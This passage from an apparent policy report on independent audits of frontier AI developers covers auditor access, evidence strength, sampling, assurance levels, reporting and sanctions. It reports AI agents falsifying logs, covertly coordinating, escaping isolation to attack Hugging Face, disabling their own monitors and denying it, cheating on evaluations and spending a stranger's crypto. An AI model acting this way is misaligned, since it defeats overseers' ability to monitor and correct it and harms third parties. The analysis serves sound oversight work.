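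Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Nightingale's concern that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

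### What the reviewers have published

Most public results so far come from earlier reviews. McCandlish said METR's study of Anthropic's research speed was separate from the embedded programme, and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI started only in December.

A reviewer can accept confidential material and still criticise the company that supplied it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for this review. METR also used material from its review of an earlier Anthropic report, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For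 instance, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The public learned less from OpenAI's summer pilot. METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two nonprofits had agreed not to disclose independently whether it had done so. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether anything had been removed. The November agreements with Apollo and Transluce are better in this respect.

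### What a legal right of access would add

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't send them away, whereas METR works at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

Voluntary terms can also change with the company's willingness to cooperate or the evaluator's bargaining power. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

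A legal right would give every auditor a minimum level of access without negotiation, and would also cover developers that don't invite auditors. From 2028, Illinois will entitle auditors to materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but a stronger law would explicitly cover what current agreements restrict. METR has proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Legislators could add a right to interview any employee, a maximum delay before publication and an unredacted report for the regulator. They could also bar developers from dismissing employees who answer an auditor's questions.

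The developer would still need to protect its secrets, so most of the safeguards would remain, along with their costs. A thief could also steal an unredacted report from the regulator. Disputes over access could end up in court, and a developer might release a new model before a judge decided whether the auditor could examine the old one. The law could reduce the incentive to delay by treating withheld evidence as a failed check, as ICAO does.

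Auditors can demand only the records they know about. Their right to documents therefore needs to include access to the systems that store them, so that they can search for records such as a second access log instead of relying on the developer to mention them.

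## Testing the evidence and stating how much has been verified

An auditor who can see a developer's records still has to decide how far to trust them. Suppose a developer granted access to the systems that hold its model weights 200 times last year. Its rules require a manager to approve each grant beforehand, and the auditor has to find out whether managers did. The auditor could read the policy, question the staff or hire someone to break in, but some of these methods would prove much more than others.

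### How strong each kind of evidence is

Auditors usually start with documents, such as the access policy and the instructions for managers. These show what the company wants to happen, but they are weak evidence that it did happen, because employees may not follow even an excellent policy.

Interviews can uncover things no document records, such as a manager's habit of approving requests in batches without reading them. But people forget, or tell the auditor what their employer would like to hear, so it helps to ask several people the same questions separately. Auditors can also grow too friendly with the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside employees was a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo made a similar point about auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks.

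In a walk-through, the auditor watches one request being handled from start to finish. For example, an employee asks for access, a manager approves it and an administrator opens the account. This shows whether the procedure can work and where somebody could skip a step. But it covers only one case, and everyone involved takes more care than usual because they are being watched.

Records are stronger evidence if the auditor draws them directly from the system. The auditor can export all 200 grants and look for an earlier approval of each one. However, a person may have falsified the records, and in an AI company a model could have done so too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Many had studied how to falsify the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the logs contained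 some false entries. The false entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out that an agent had altered a log without leaving a trace. Logs are therefore better evidence if neither the staff nor the models can edit them.

A configuration check examines a system's current settings. If the software refuses to open an account without an approval, the auditor has good reason to expect that future accounts will follow the rule. But an administrator could have turned that setting on the week before the audit, so the auditor also needs the history of changes to it.

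In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break into a system. They can find dangers that a review of settings would miss, because two flaws that look harmless separately may be serious together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. A penetration test can prove that a system has a fault, but it provides little evidence that the system is secure if the testers fail to break in.

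### How many records to check

Auditors often check a sample to save time. Suppose five of the 200 grants broke the rule, and the auditor draws 30 at random and leaves 170 unread. The chance that the first bad grant is among the unread ones is 170/200. If it is, 169 unread places remain among the other 199 grants, so the chance for the second is 169/199, and so on. The chance of missing all five is:

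170/200 × 169/199 × 168/198 × 167/197 × 166/196 ≈ 0.44

The auditor would therefore have a 44% chance of reporting no violations. The table shows how this chance changes with the sample size and the number of bad grants.

| Grants checked, out of 200 | Chance of missing all of 20 bad grants | Chance of missing all of 5 | Chance of missing a single one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 44% | 85% |
| 60 | Under 0.1% | 16% | 70% |
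| 90 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 55% |
| 190 | 0% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

A sample of 30 grants is enough to detect a widespread habit of skipping approvals, but it can easily miss a few dangerous exceptions. To be 95% sure of catching a single bad grant, the auditor would have to check nearly all the grants.

A computer program can match all 200 grants to their approvals in seconds. The auditor then needs to sample only for questions that require human judgement, such as whether the manager had a good reason to approve. It also makes sense to pick out suspicious cases, such as access granted at night or to somebody about to leave the company, because the auditor is more likely to find a fault in them. But the fault rate in those cases can't show how common faults are among all 200 grants.

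The percentages in the table don't apply if the developer chooses the sample. A company that knew about the five bad grants could hand over 30 of the 195 good ones, and the auditor would be certain to miss the problem.

Even an honest company can supply too narrow a selection of evidence. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion and gave them about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. After the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and gave them 1,196. The investigators then drew 100 random messages from the online board where the agents had communicated and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

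A random sample also has to come from a complete list. If administrators opened 15 more accounts through an old system that the list leaves out, the auditor will never sample them. The auditor therefore has to find every route to the weights before sampling.

The auditor should then report what the sample can support, which is much more informative than calling the company "compliant". For example, the auditor could write that a random check of 90 grants found no violations, and that the check had about a 95% chance of finding at least one if there were five or more.

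### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader also needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor assumes | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with some internal information about it | The company's statements are true | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
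| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, samples of logs, interviews in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that disables the monitoring; tampered hardware |
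| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The access in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Well-studied cryptography is sound | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor would mostly accept the company's word that managers had approved the 200 grants. At AAL-2, the auditor would pull the records and check them. An AAL-3 auditor would follow new grants as they were made, over several years. At AAL-4, the checks would have to work even if executives and administrators conspired to hide a grant.

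Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. Any company that the Illinois law covers could afford that, so those levels are out of reach for reasons other than cost.

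The main obstacle is proving that the company has disclosed everything. An AAL-3 auditor must be able to say that the company carried out no large training run in secret, which requires a reliable account of what all its chips were doing. Brundage and colleagues call this technically challenging. AAL-4 also requires chips that can prove what they computed, laboratories that take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and several independent audit teams, in a field with only a few hundred full-time specialists.

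In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They put AAL-3 at early 2027 and AAL-4 at late 2027 at the earliest, and only if large investments began soon.

Since then, reviewers have gained much of the access that AAL-2 calls for. In February and March, METR assessed how four developers used AI internally, rather than testing a single product. It concluded that their AI agents could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation hard to shut down. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI also match the duration of an AAL-2 audit, although Apollo is examining only a few specific claims.

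METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest access, but it can't see the models' architecture, so its access falls short of AAL-3. Neither that arrangement nor OpenAI's four agreements would be enough to account for everything a company does with its computers.

More access doesn't always make a review more independent. METR allowed each company in its February study to withdraw without readers finding out. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that mattered little to its assessment. One reason was to preserve its working relationships with the companies.

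An audit can also be accurate about the systems it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might find the main product well protected while a customer's data centre holds a special version with weaker safeguards. Similarly, the public website might be secure while the servers used for training are exposed. An assurance level therefore means little unless the report also lists which systems the auditor examined and which it left out.

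### What completed reviews checked and found

Most published reviews of frontier developers have examined claims about what models can or might do, and few have checked whether staff followed a rule like the one about access. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes several ways to check claims about models. Reviewers can repeat the developer's tests, which may expose mistakes in how the developer ran them. They can also judge the method, for instance whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge. They can also examine the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe.

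OpenAI describes much of its outside testing as open-ended, with each team using its own methods. It also asked outside experts to review its own method for testing gpt-oss, a pair of models that it released for anyone to download in 2025. The test was meant to show how dangerous the models could become if somebody retrained them to cause harm. Such a review can improve a test, but the Forum notes that it can't catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test.

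METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's whole argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage, such as hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training of later models. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning.

Anthropic's main evidence that the model couldn't work on its own at a dangerous level was a survey of 16 employees. METR doubted that a survey would reliably detect new abilities and recommended tests that could rule them out. Automated monitoring covered only 10% of the use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and METR wanted this closer to 100%. METR disagreed most with Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, because the model might have recognised them as tests.

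Anthropic's answers to METR's questions made METR more confident in some respects and less in others. An automated scan for training exercises that might reward seeking power had failed on 4% of the exercises, but METR was reassured to learn that people had then done a basic check of those. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment on covert sabotage had been faulty. The fault probably made the model look more capable than it was, but it led METR to expect undetected problems in other experiments.

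Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. This shows that a review can improve a company's reasoning before outsiders rely on it. But Anthropic could veto publication, and METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who had to decide before release would not have that evidence.

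A shorter evaluation can go wrong in other ways. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had tried to estimate how long a software task could take a human before the model's success rate fell to 50%. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of its figures robust.

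METR was encouraged that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught some misbehaviour and that the company had reported it. But it warned that a conventional evaluation before release could not show whether models were learning to evade the monitoring. According to OpenAI's later timeline, AI agents gained administrator access to one of the company's shared internal systems on the day METR published this assessment. METR had been testing a model through a remote connection and could not have seen this.

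Reviewers with more access to the company's systems found more specific faults. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with all their user's permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its deployed safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

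### Would an annual audit have caught the 2026 incidents?

The agents that gained administrator access in June later attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to May, when agents in training discovered they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages. They also used the store to reach the internet, which they were not supposed to do.

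An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the store in early July did not know what it meant. Staff rebuilt the store, which erased the notes, and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. About 700 of them then took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate.

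An annual audit in March would have come too early to detect any of this. An audit in June might also have missed it if the auditor checked only compliance. OpenAI was monitoring many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. Unless OpenAI's rules required it to monitor them, the auditor would have had no violation to report. OpenAI introduced such a requirement for its more capable models after the attack.

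An auditor who also judged whether the rules were adequate could have asked why some tests had no monitoring. Interviews might have reached the team that saw the messages in May. The flaws in the store were previously unknown, so checking its settings would have been very unlikely to reveal them, but a penetration test might have exposed one. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

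The two October incidents were much briefer. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as permission to switch off the alerts, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a program's monitor while moving the program and then denied doing so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

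If alerts were off for three days and an auditor checked the settings on one random day of the year, the chance of seeing the problem would be less than 1%. Searching the history of changes for removed monitors would improve the odds. An annual audit would be more useful for testing whether the company can detect such a change itself. The auditor could switch off a monitor on a harmless program and time how long it took somebody to notice.

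A compliance audit would have had a better chance of catching a mistake that OpenAI disclosed in May, because the company had broken a clear rule of its own. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, an online news post, reports that the company had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released models during training, which its policy ruled out. Such grading could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. An auditor who read only the policy would have missed the breach, but one who checked what each training run rewarded could have found it, though perhaps only after the models were in public use.

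Auditors who rely on a developer's list of incidents may also miss those the developer has not yet discovered. In October OpenAI published four cases from June, including one where a model had spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. The company had discovered three of them only in August or September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). An auditor who read the incident log in July would not have found those three, even if every employee had been honest, but could have searched a random sample of the agents' raw activity records that month.

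Evidence from outside the company can also help. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which OpenAI did not control.

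OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued the company a month later and referred to 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The two counts may use different definitions, so the gap does not prove concealment. An auditor with access to the records could find out why they differ.

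### Findings that go out of date

A finding can also be correct on the day of the audit and wrong a week later. The developer might give a model a new tool, relax a filter or move the weights to another data centre. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors could examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review a new model when the developer trains or releases it, and use software to monitor settings that change daily.

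They also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds. For example, an auditor might certify that the weights are protected as long as they stay on the listed systems, no more than 40 accounts can copy them, and the storage log keeps running. If a program detected a 41st account, the certificate would lapse until the auditor had investigated. Readers would then learn of the change without waiting for the next annual report.

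This works best for things a program can count. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review. If every small update triggered one, auditors would spend their time on trivial changes. But if only major releases did, many small updates could add up to a very different system without any review.

Serious incidents are a more obvious trigger for outside investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

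Such an investigation might start too late to prevent harm. OpenAI opened a security incident over the software store on 5 July, and the agents were communicating again three days later. An outside team could have helped only if it had already been on call with the authority to delay the restart. METR and Redwood began work at OpenAI on 29 July, ten days after the alert that revealed the attack. The intrusion was over by then, though their investigation helped explain what had happened.

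The developer also usually decides whether an event is serious enough to report. Objective triggers would leave it less discretion. For example, a law could require an outside review whenever an agent reached the internet from a system meant to be isolated, even if the company thought no harm had resulted.

Continuous monitoring avoids the wait but creates new risks. A live feed of a developer's security settings would be valuable to a thief, so the auditor would have to protect it. The monitoring can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents switched it off in October. An auditor could detect such a failure by having every monitor send a regular signal to a separate system that the developer's staff and agents can't edit, and by treating a missing signal as an alarm.

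## Reporting findings and getting them corrected

An auditor who finds a gap in the protection of model weights has to describe it precisely enough for the developer to fix it, without helping anyone steal the weights. The auditor therefore needs more than one version of the report. Someone also has to make sure that the developer fixes the gap, and decide what happens if it doesn't.

### What a usable report contains

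Brundage and colleagues want each report to state what the auditor examined, what the auditor left out and why. A reader will worry more about an unexamined data centre if the developer refused access than if the auditor ran out of time. The report should also give the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind them and recommended fixes. Another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions.

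Engineers need more detail about each finding. A finding about the rule for copying weights might read as follows, with invented facts:

*Two of last year's 280 copies went to a server outside the protected systems. The network log shows both transfers, on 4 May. About 60 engineers could open the files there. The auditor could not establish whether anyone did, because the server kept no record of access.*

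Without the last sentence, a reader might assume that nobody had opened the files.

### Who should receive which version

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a standard summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The table adds other governments, which could receive roughly as much information as ICAO gives its member states about airport security.

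| Reader | Version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Board and senior executives | Full report | They can order and pay for repairs |
| Regulator | Full report, on secure equipment | It has to judge the redactions and any penalty |
| Other governments | Scope, overall result, and whether a critical finding has missed its deadline | Their citizens share the risk, but their spies could use the details |
| Public | Scope, assurance level, conclusions, and the number of findings at each grade, including overdue ones | Readers can follow progress without learning where the weaknesses are |

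DLA Piper (2026) notes that Illinois officials have no explicit right to the full report, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* tells businesses that developers will share it with the state.

Under President Trump's accord, an independent committee of each company's directors receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CNA reported that the signatories aim to have these committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

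A company's directors can get a flaw fixed faster than any official can, but they answer to shareholders who profit from an early release. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials keep the ability to check compliance and enforce it (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Officials would need the full report to do this properly.

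The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo a yearly audit. According to the European Commission, platforms must send it the audit report without undue delay but have up to three months to publish the report. A similar gap could give an AI developer time to fix a security flaw before the public learned of it.

### From a finding to its correction

The auditor first grades each finding by what the weakness would allow. A finding is critical if someone could use it now to take the weights or disable the controls on a dangerous model. It is major if a required control is missing or broken but another control still blocks the attack, and minor if it is an isolated lapse with little effect. The number of violations is a poor guide to severity. One forgotten server with a copy of the weights and an open internet connection is a critical finding, even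 if managers approved every other copy.

The developer then has a right of reply. Brundage and colleagues would let it correct factual errors and supply missing evidence before the report is final. The auditor would record the objections and respond to them, and an arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes without holding up the audit. If the developer disputes a critical grade, that grade should apply until someone overturns it, so that the developer can't delay its effect by objecting.

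The next step is a corrective action plan, which gives each repair a person responsible, a date, the evidence that will show it worked, and a temporary protection until then. European platforms must write something similar within a month of receiving an auditor's recommendations. They set out what they will do and, where they reject a recommendation, give their reasons and any alternative measures (Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025), for example, is dated September 2025 and responds to an audit report adopted on 1 September.

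Letting a developer explain why it rejected a recommendation is sensible, since auditors sometimes give bad advice. But a written explanation doesn't protect the weights, so for a critical finding the developer should have to prove that its alternative works.

Only the auditor should be able to close a finding, and only after a re-test. If 5% of copies lacked an approval before the repair, the auditor needs to check about 59 new copies and find them all properly approved to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below 5% (0.95^59 is just under 0.05). A developer that makes 300 copies a year would take about 72 days to produce that many, so an auditor who returned after two weeks would have only about 12 to check.

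### A timetable with an urgent route

The next table gives one possible timetable for ordinary findings, counted from the debriefing at the end of the audit.

| Day | Step | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor presents preliminary findings and grades | The developer can start repairs at once |
| 30 | Draft report | Half of ICAO's 60 days, because the auditor can still consult the records |
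| 40 | The developer replies | Ten days is enough to find a missing record but leaves little time to bargain over wording |
| 50 | Final report to the board and regulator | The auditor needs time to check the replies |
| 80 | Corrective action plan and public summary | Platforms get a month for their plans; governments get longer from ICAO, but may need several ministries to agree |
| 110 | Major findings repaired | Procedures and software can change within weeks; slower work, such as new hardware, needs temporary protection and dated stages |
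| 185 | Re-test of major findings | 75 days allow enough new records to build up |
| Next annual audit | Re-test of minor findings | A separate visit would cost more than the risk justifies |

A developer may release a new model or two in 185 days, which is why the plan has to include temporary protections.

These intervals are far too long if the weights are exposed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, copying it would take more than 18 days. The urgent timetable assumes there is no such cap, and starts when the auditor discovers the weakness.

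| Time | Step | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | The auditor alerts the head of security and one director | A theft could take minutes, and the head of security may be part of the problem |
| 24 hours | The developer saves the logs and blocks the route; the auditor informs the regulator | Engineers need some time to avoid cutting off the wrong system |
| 72 hours | The developer reports whether anyone used the weakness; the regulator confirms or lowers the grade | Searching the logs takes longer than blocking the route |
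| 7 days | Permanent repair, or a temporary one that the regulator accepts | A hurried repair can open a new hole |
| 14 days | A different team re-tests and tries to remove a harmless dummy file | The team needs several days to attack the repaired system |
| 15 days | If the re-test fails, the regulator restricts use of the affected systems and alerts other governments | The developer has had two weeks and help from the auditor |
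| 90 days at the latest | The public learns that there was a critical finding, without technical details | A fixed date stops the developer from keeping it secret indefinitely |

The developer has to save the logs before making repairs, because a repair can destroy evidence. In July, OpenAI staff erased the agents' notes when they rebuilt the software store.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, has a slower first step. According to *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, a verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. That deadline may suit a judgement about what a model can do, but not a security flaw that exposes its weights.

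### What a sanction would cost the developer

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the Illinois maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is 0.006% of revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times as much. The table also includes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress that would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the bill's daily penalties.

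| Penalty | Maximum | Share of revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 30 days at $2 million a day | $60 million | 0.12% | 11 hours |
| The same bill, 30 days of defying an emergency order at $20 million a day | $600 million | 1.2% | 4 days |
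| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

Illinois might be able to collect more than the table shows, because the state legislature capped the penalty for each violation but set no rule for counting violations. If a court treated 12 unapproved copies of the weights as 12 violations, the maximum would be $34 million, still under 0.1% of revenue.

A fine also has to exceed what the developer gains by ignoring the finding. If a new model would add 5% to revenue, a two-week delay for repairs costs about $96 million. A developer that saw an even chance of escaping a fine would have to expect one above $192 million for the delay to be cheaper. The maximum European fine is high enough, but the Commission may fine a company much less, and European law doesn't require these audits.

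Publishing audit findings costs the state almost nothing and needs no court case. It works if customers, investors or other governments react. In ICAO's experience, the threat of disclosure often gets easy faults fixed, but many harder ones remain after disclosure.

Losing contracts could hurt the developer more than a fine. If a tenth of its revenue came from customers who insisted on a satisfactory audit, it could lose $5 billion. National Law Review expects the Illinois audits to affect contracts and the checks companies make before buying AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for defence and health. But customers with no good alternative, including governments, may keep buying regardless of what the auditor found.

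Insurers could raise premiums or refuse cover, but only if they would have to pay for the harm. Some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly and to buy only from frontier developers whose insurance explicitly covers AI.

Courts can order compensation in proportion to the damage, which may be far more than any fine. The SAFE AI Act would add to developers' liability, and Kupor has pointed to existing product-liability law. The Illinois Act gives victims no new right to sue. Even a cyberattack victim who has the right to sue may never learn that the attacker used a stolen model, or which developer it was stolen from. And a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

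### Should release depend on passing an audit?

A bar on release takes effect before customers can misuse the model, whereas compensation comes after the harm. It also costs the developer more when the model is more valuable, so legislators don't have to guess the right fine. A developer that stops to make repairs is less likely to fall behind, because its competitors must meet the same requirement. Sexton points out that the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public.

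Sexton also argues that the government can already block models, but does so unpredictably. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control order that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. A standing procedure would at least give every developer the same test.

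A narrow bar on release would forbid a developer to release a new model while a critical finding was open, and a broad one would require it to show before every release that the model was safe enough. The MONITOR Act takes the broad form and would rely on independent verification organisations. Under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would test models even before the developer used them internally.

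Sexton concedes that developers release models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. Delaying the model worth $2.5 billion a year for a 60-day review would cost about $411 million in lost revenue, and users would have to wait for its benefits.

One reply is to set a time limit. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model and possibly 30 more. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects developers from slow officials, but an understaffed agency would let models through without reviewing them. Sexton says CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has a budget of $15 million and needs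 at least $100 million. The narrow bar would cause less delay, because auditors examine security during the year and a developer with no critical finding would not have to wait.

A government could use its power over releases to punish a company it disliked, and Sexton asks whether that happened with Fable 5. Developers could also capture the process, since they pay the verification organisations under the FRONTIER Act and try to shape the law, as Anthropic did with its draft bill. Officials would have less room for favouritism if they had to publish their criteria, give reasons and let each order expire unless they renewed it. A levy would remove the developer's control over the auditor's fee. But someone would still have to interpret the criteria, and lobbyists will concentrate on that person.

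Tests can be unreliable because a model may recognise a test, or cheat on it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR evaluated it. Supporters of a broad bar argue that weak tests are a reason to make the developer prove safety. That is reasonable in principle, but if nobody can prove safety, officials must either stop every release or accept arguments they can't check. The narrow bar mostly avoids this problem, since an auditor can show that an attacker could reach the model's weights.

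Neither kind of bar helps much if the danger comes before release. Broadband Breakfast notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. Blocking a release also does not secure exposed weights. A regulator therefore also needs the power to restrict training and internal use, which the commerce secretary would have under the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

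Kupor has warned that slowing AI development at home would not stop other countries from advancing. If a review takes 60 days, an American developer may lose up to 60 days of its lead. The bar could cover foreign companies that sell in the United States, but not what they do elsewhere. The objection is much weaker against the narrow bar, because a rival that steals the weights gains far more than 60 days. It is strongest against broad reviews that add time without finding dangers.

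### Developers that delay or refuse

Under the Illinois Act, a developer that hired no auditor in 2028 would face a penalty of at most $1 million. A moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit may cost more than that, so refusing could be cheaper than complying, at least in the first year.

A daily fine would change that calculation. At $2 million a day, the lower rate in the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer that held out for 60 days would owe $120 million. The regulator should also set the dates of the audit. If the developer kept the auditor out, the auditor would still report on time and mark every check it couldn't make as failed, following ICAO's rule on missing evidence.

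A security team responding to an attack can't spend its days with auditors, so the regulator might allow one postponement of up to 30 days. The urgent route should stay open in the meantime, because a hidden weakness matters most during an attack. Developers should get extra time for repairs only if they have temporary protection in place, and the public summary should list these extensions.

If release depends on the audit, the developer has its own reason to finish quickly. The pressure then shifts to the auditor, who may hear every day how much a delay is costing. If a regulator chose and paid the auditor, that would relieve some of the pressure.

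### Clean reports that reassure too much

The first audits under the Digital Services Act show that a long report can omit what readers most want to know. EU rules require auditors to assess all audited obligations with a "reasonable level of assurance" (Eurlexa). For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the reports that 19 providers published at the end of 2024.

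The accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, arguing that the Commission was investigating the company and might hold contrary evidence. For the other obligations, EY mostly copied the legal text as its criteria, adding Facebook's own definitions where the company had them. Its contract ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. At YouTube, EY checked that the recommendation system's documentation and code matched what the company had published, but expressly gave no assurance on the design or operation of its algorithms. Someone who heard only that YouTube had been independently audited could easily think EY had given that assurance.

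FTI Consulting, which audited X, examined the company's risk assessments despite an open investigation and reported seeing no evidence that they were robust. It also found many more violations than most other auditors. Holznagel acknowledges that X may have complied less, so the comparison doesn't prove that FTI was stricter. The disclaimers are stronger evidence because the auditors wrote them themselves.

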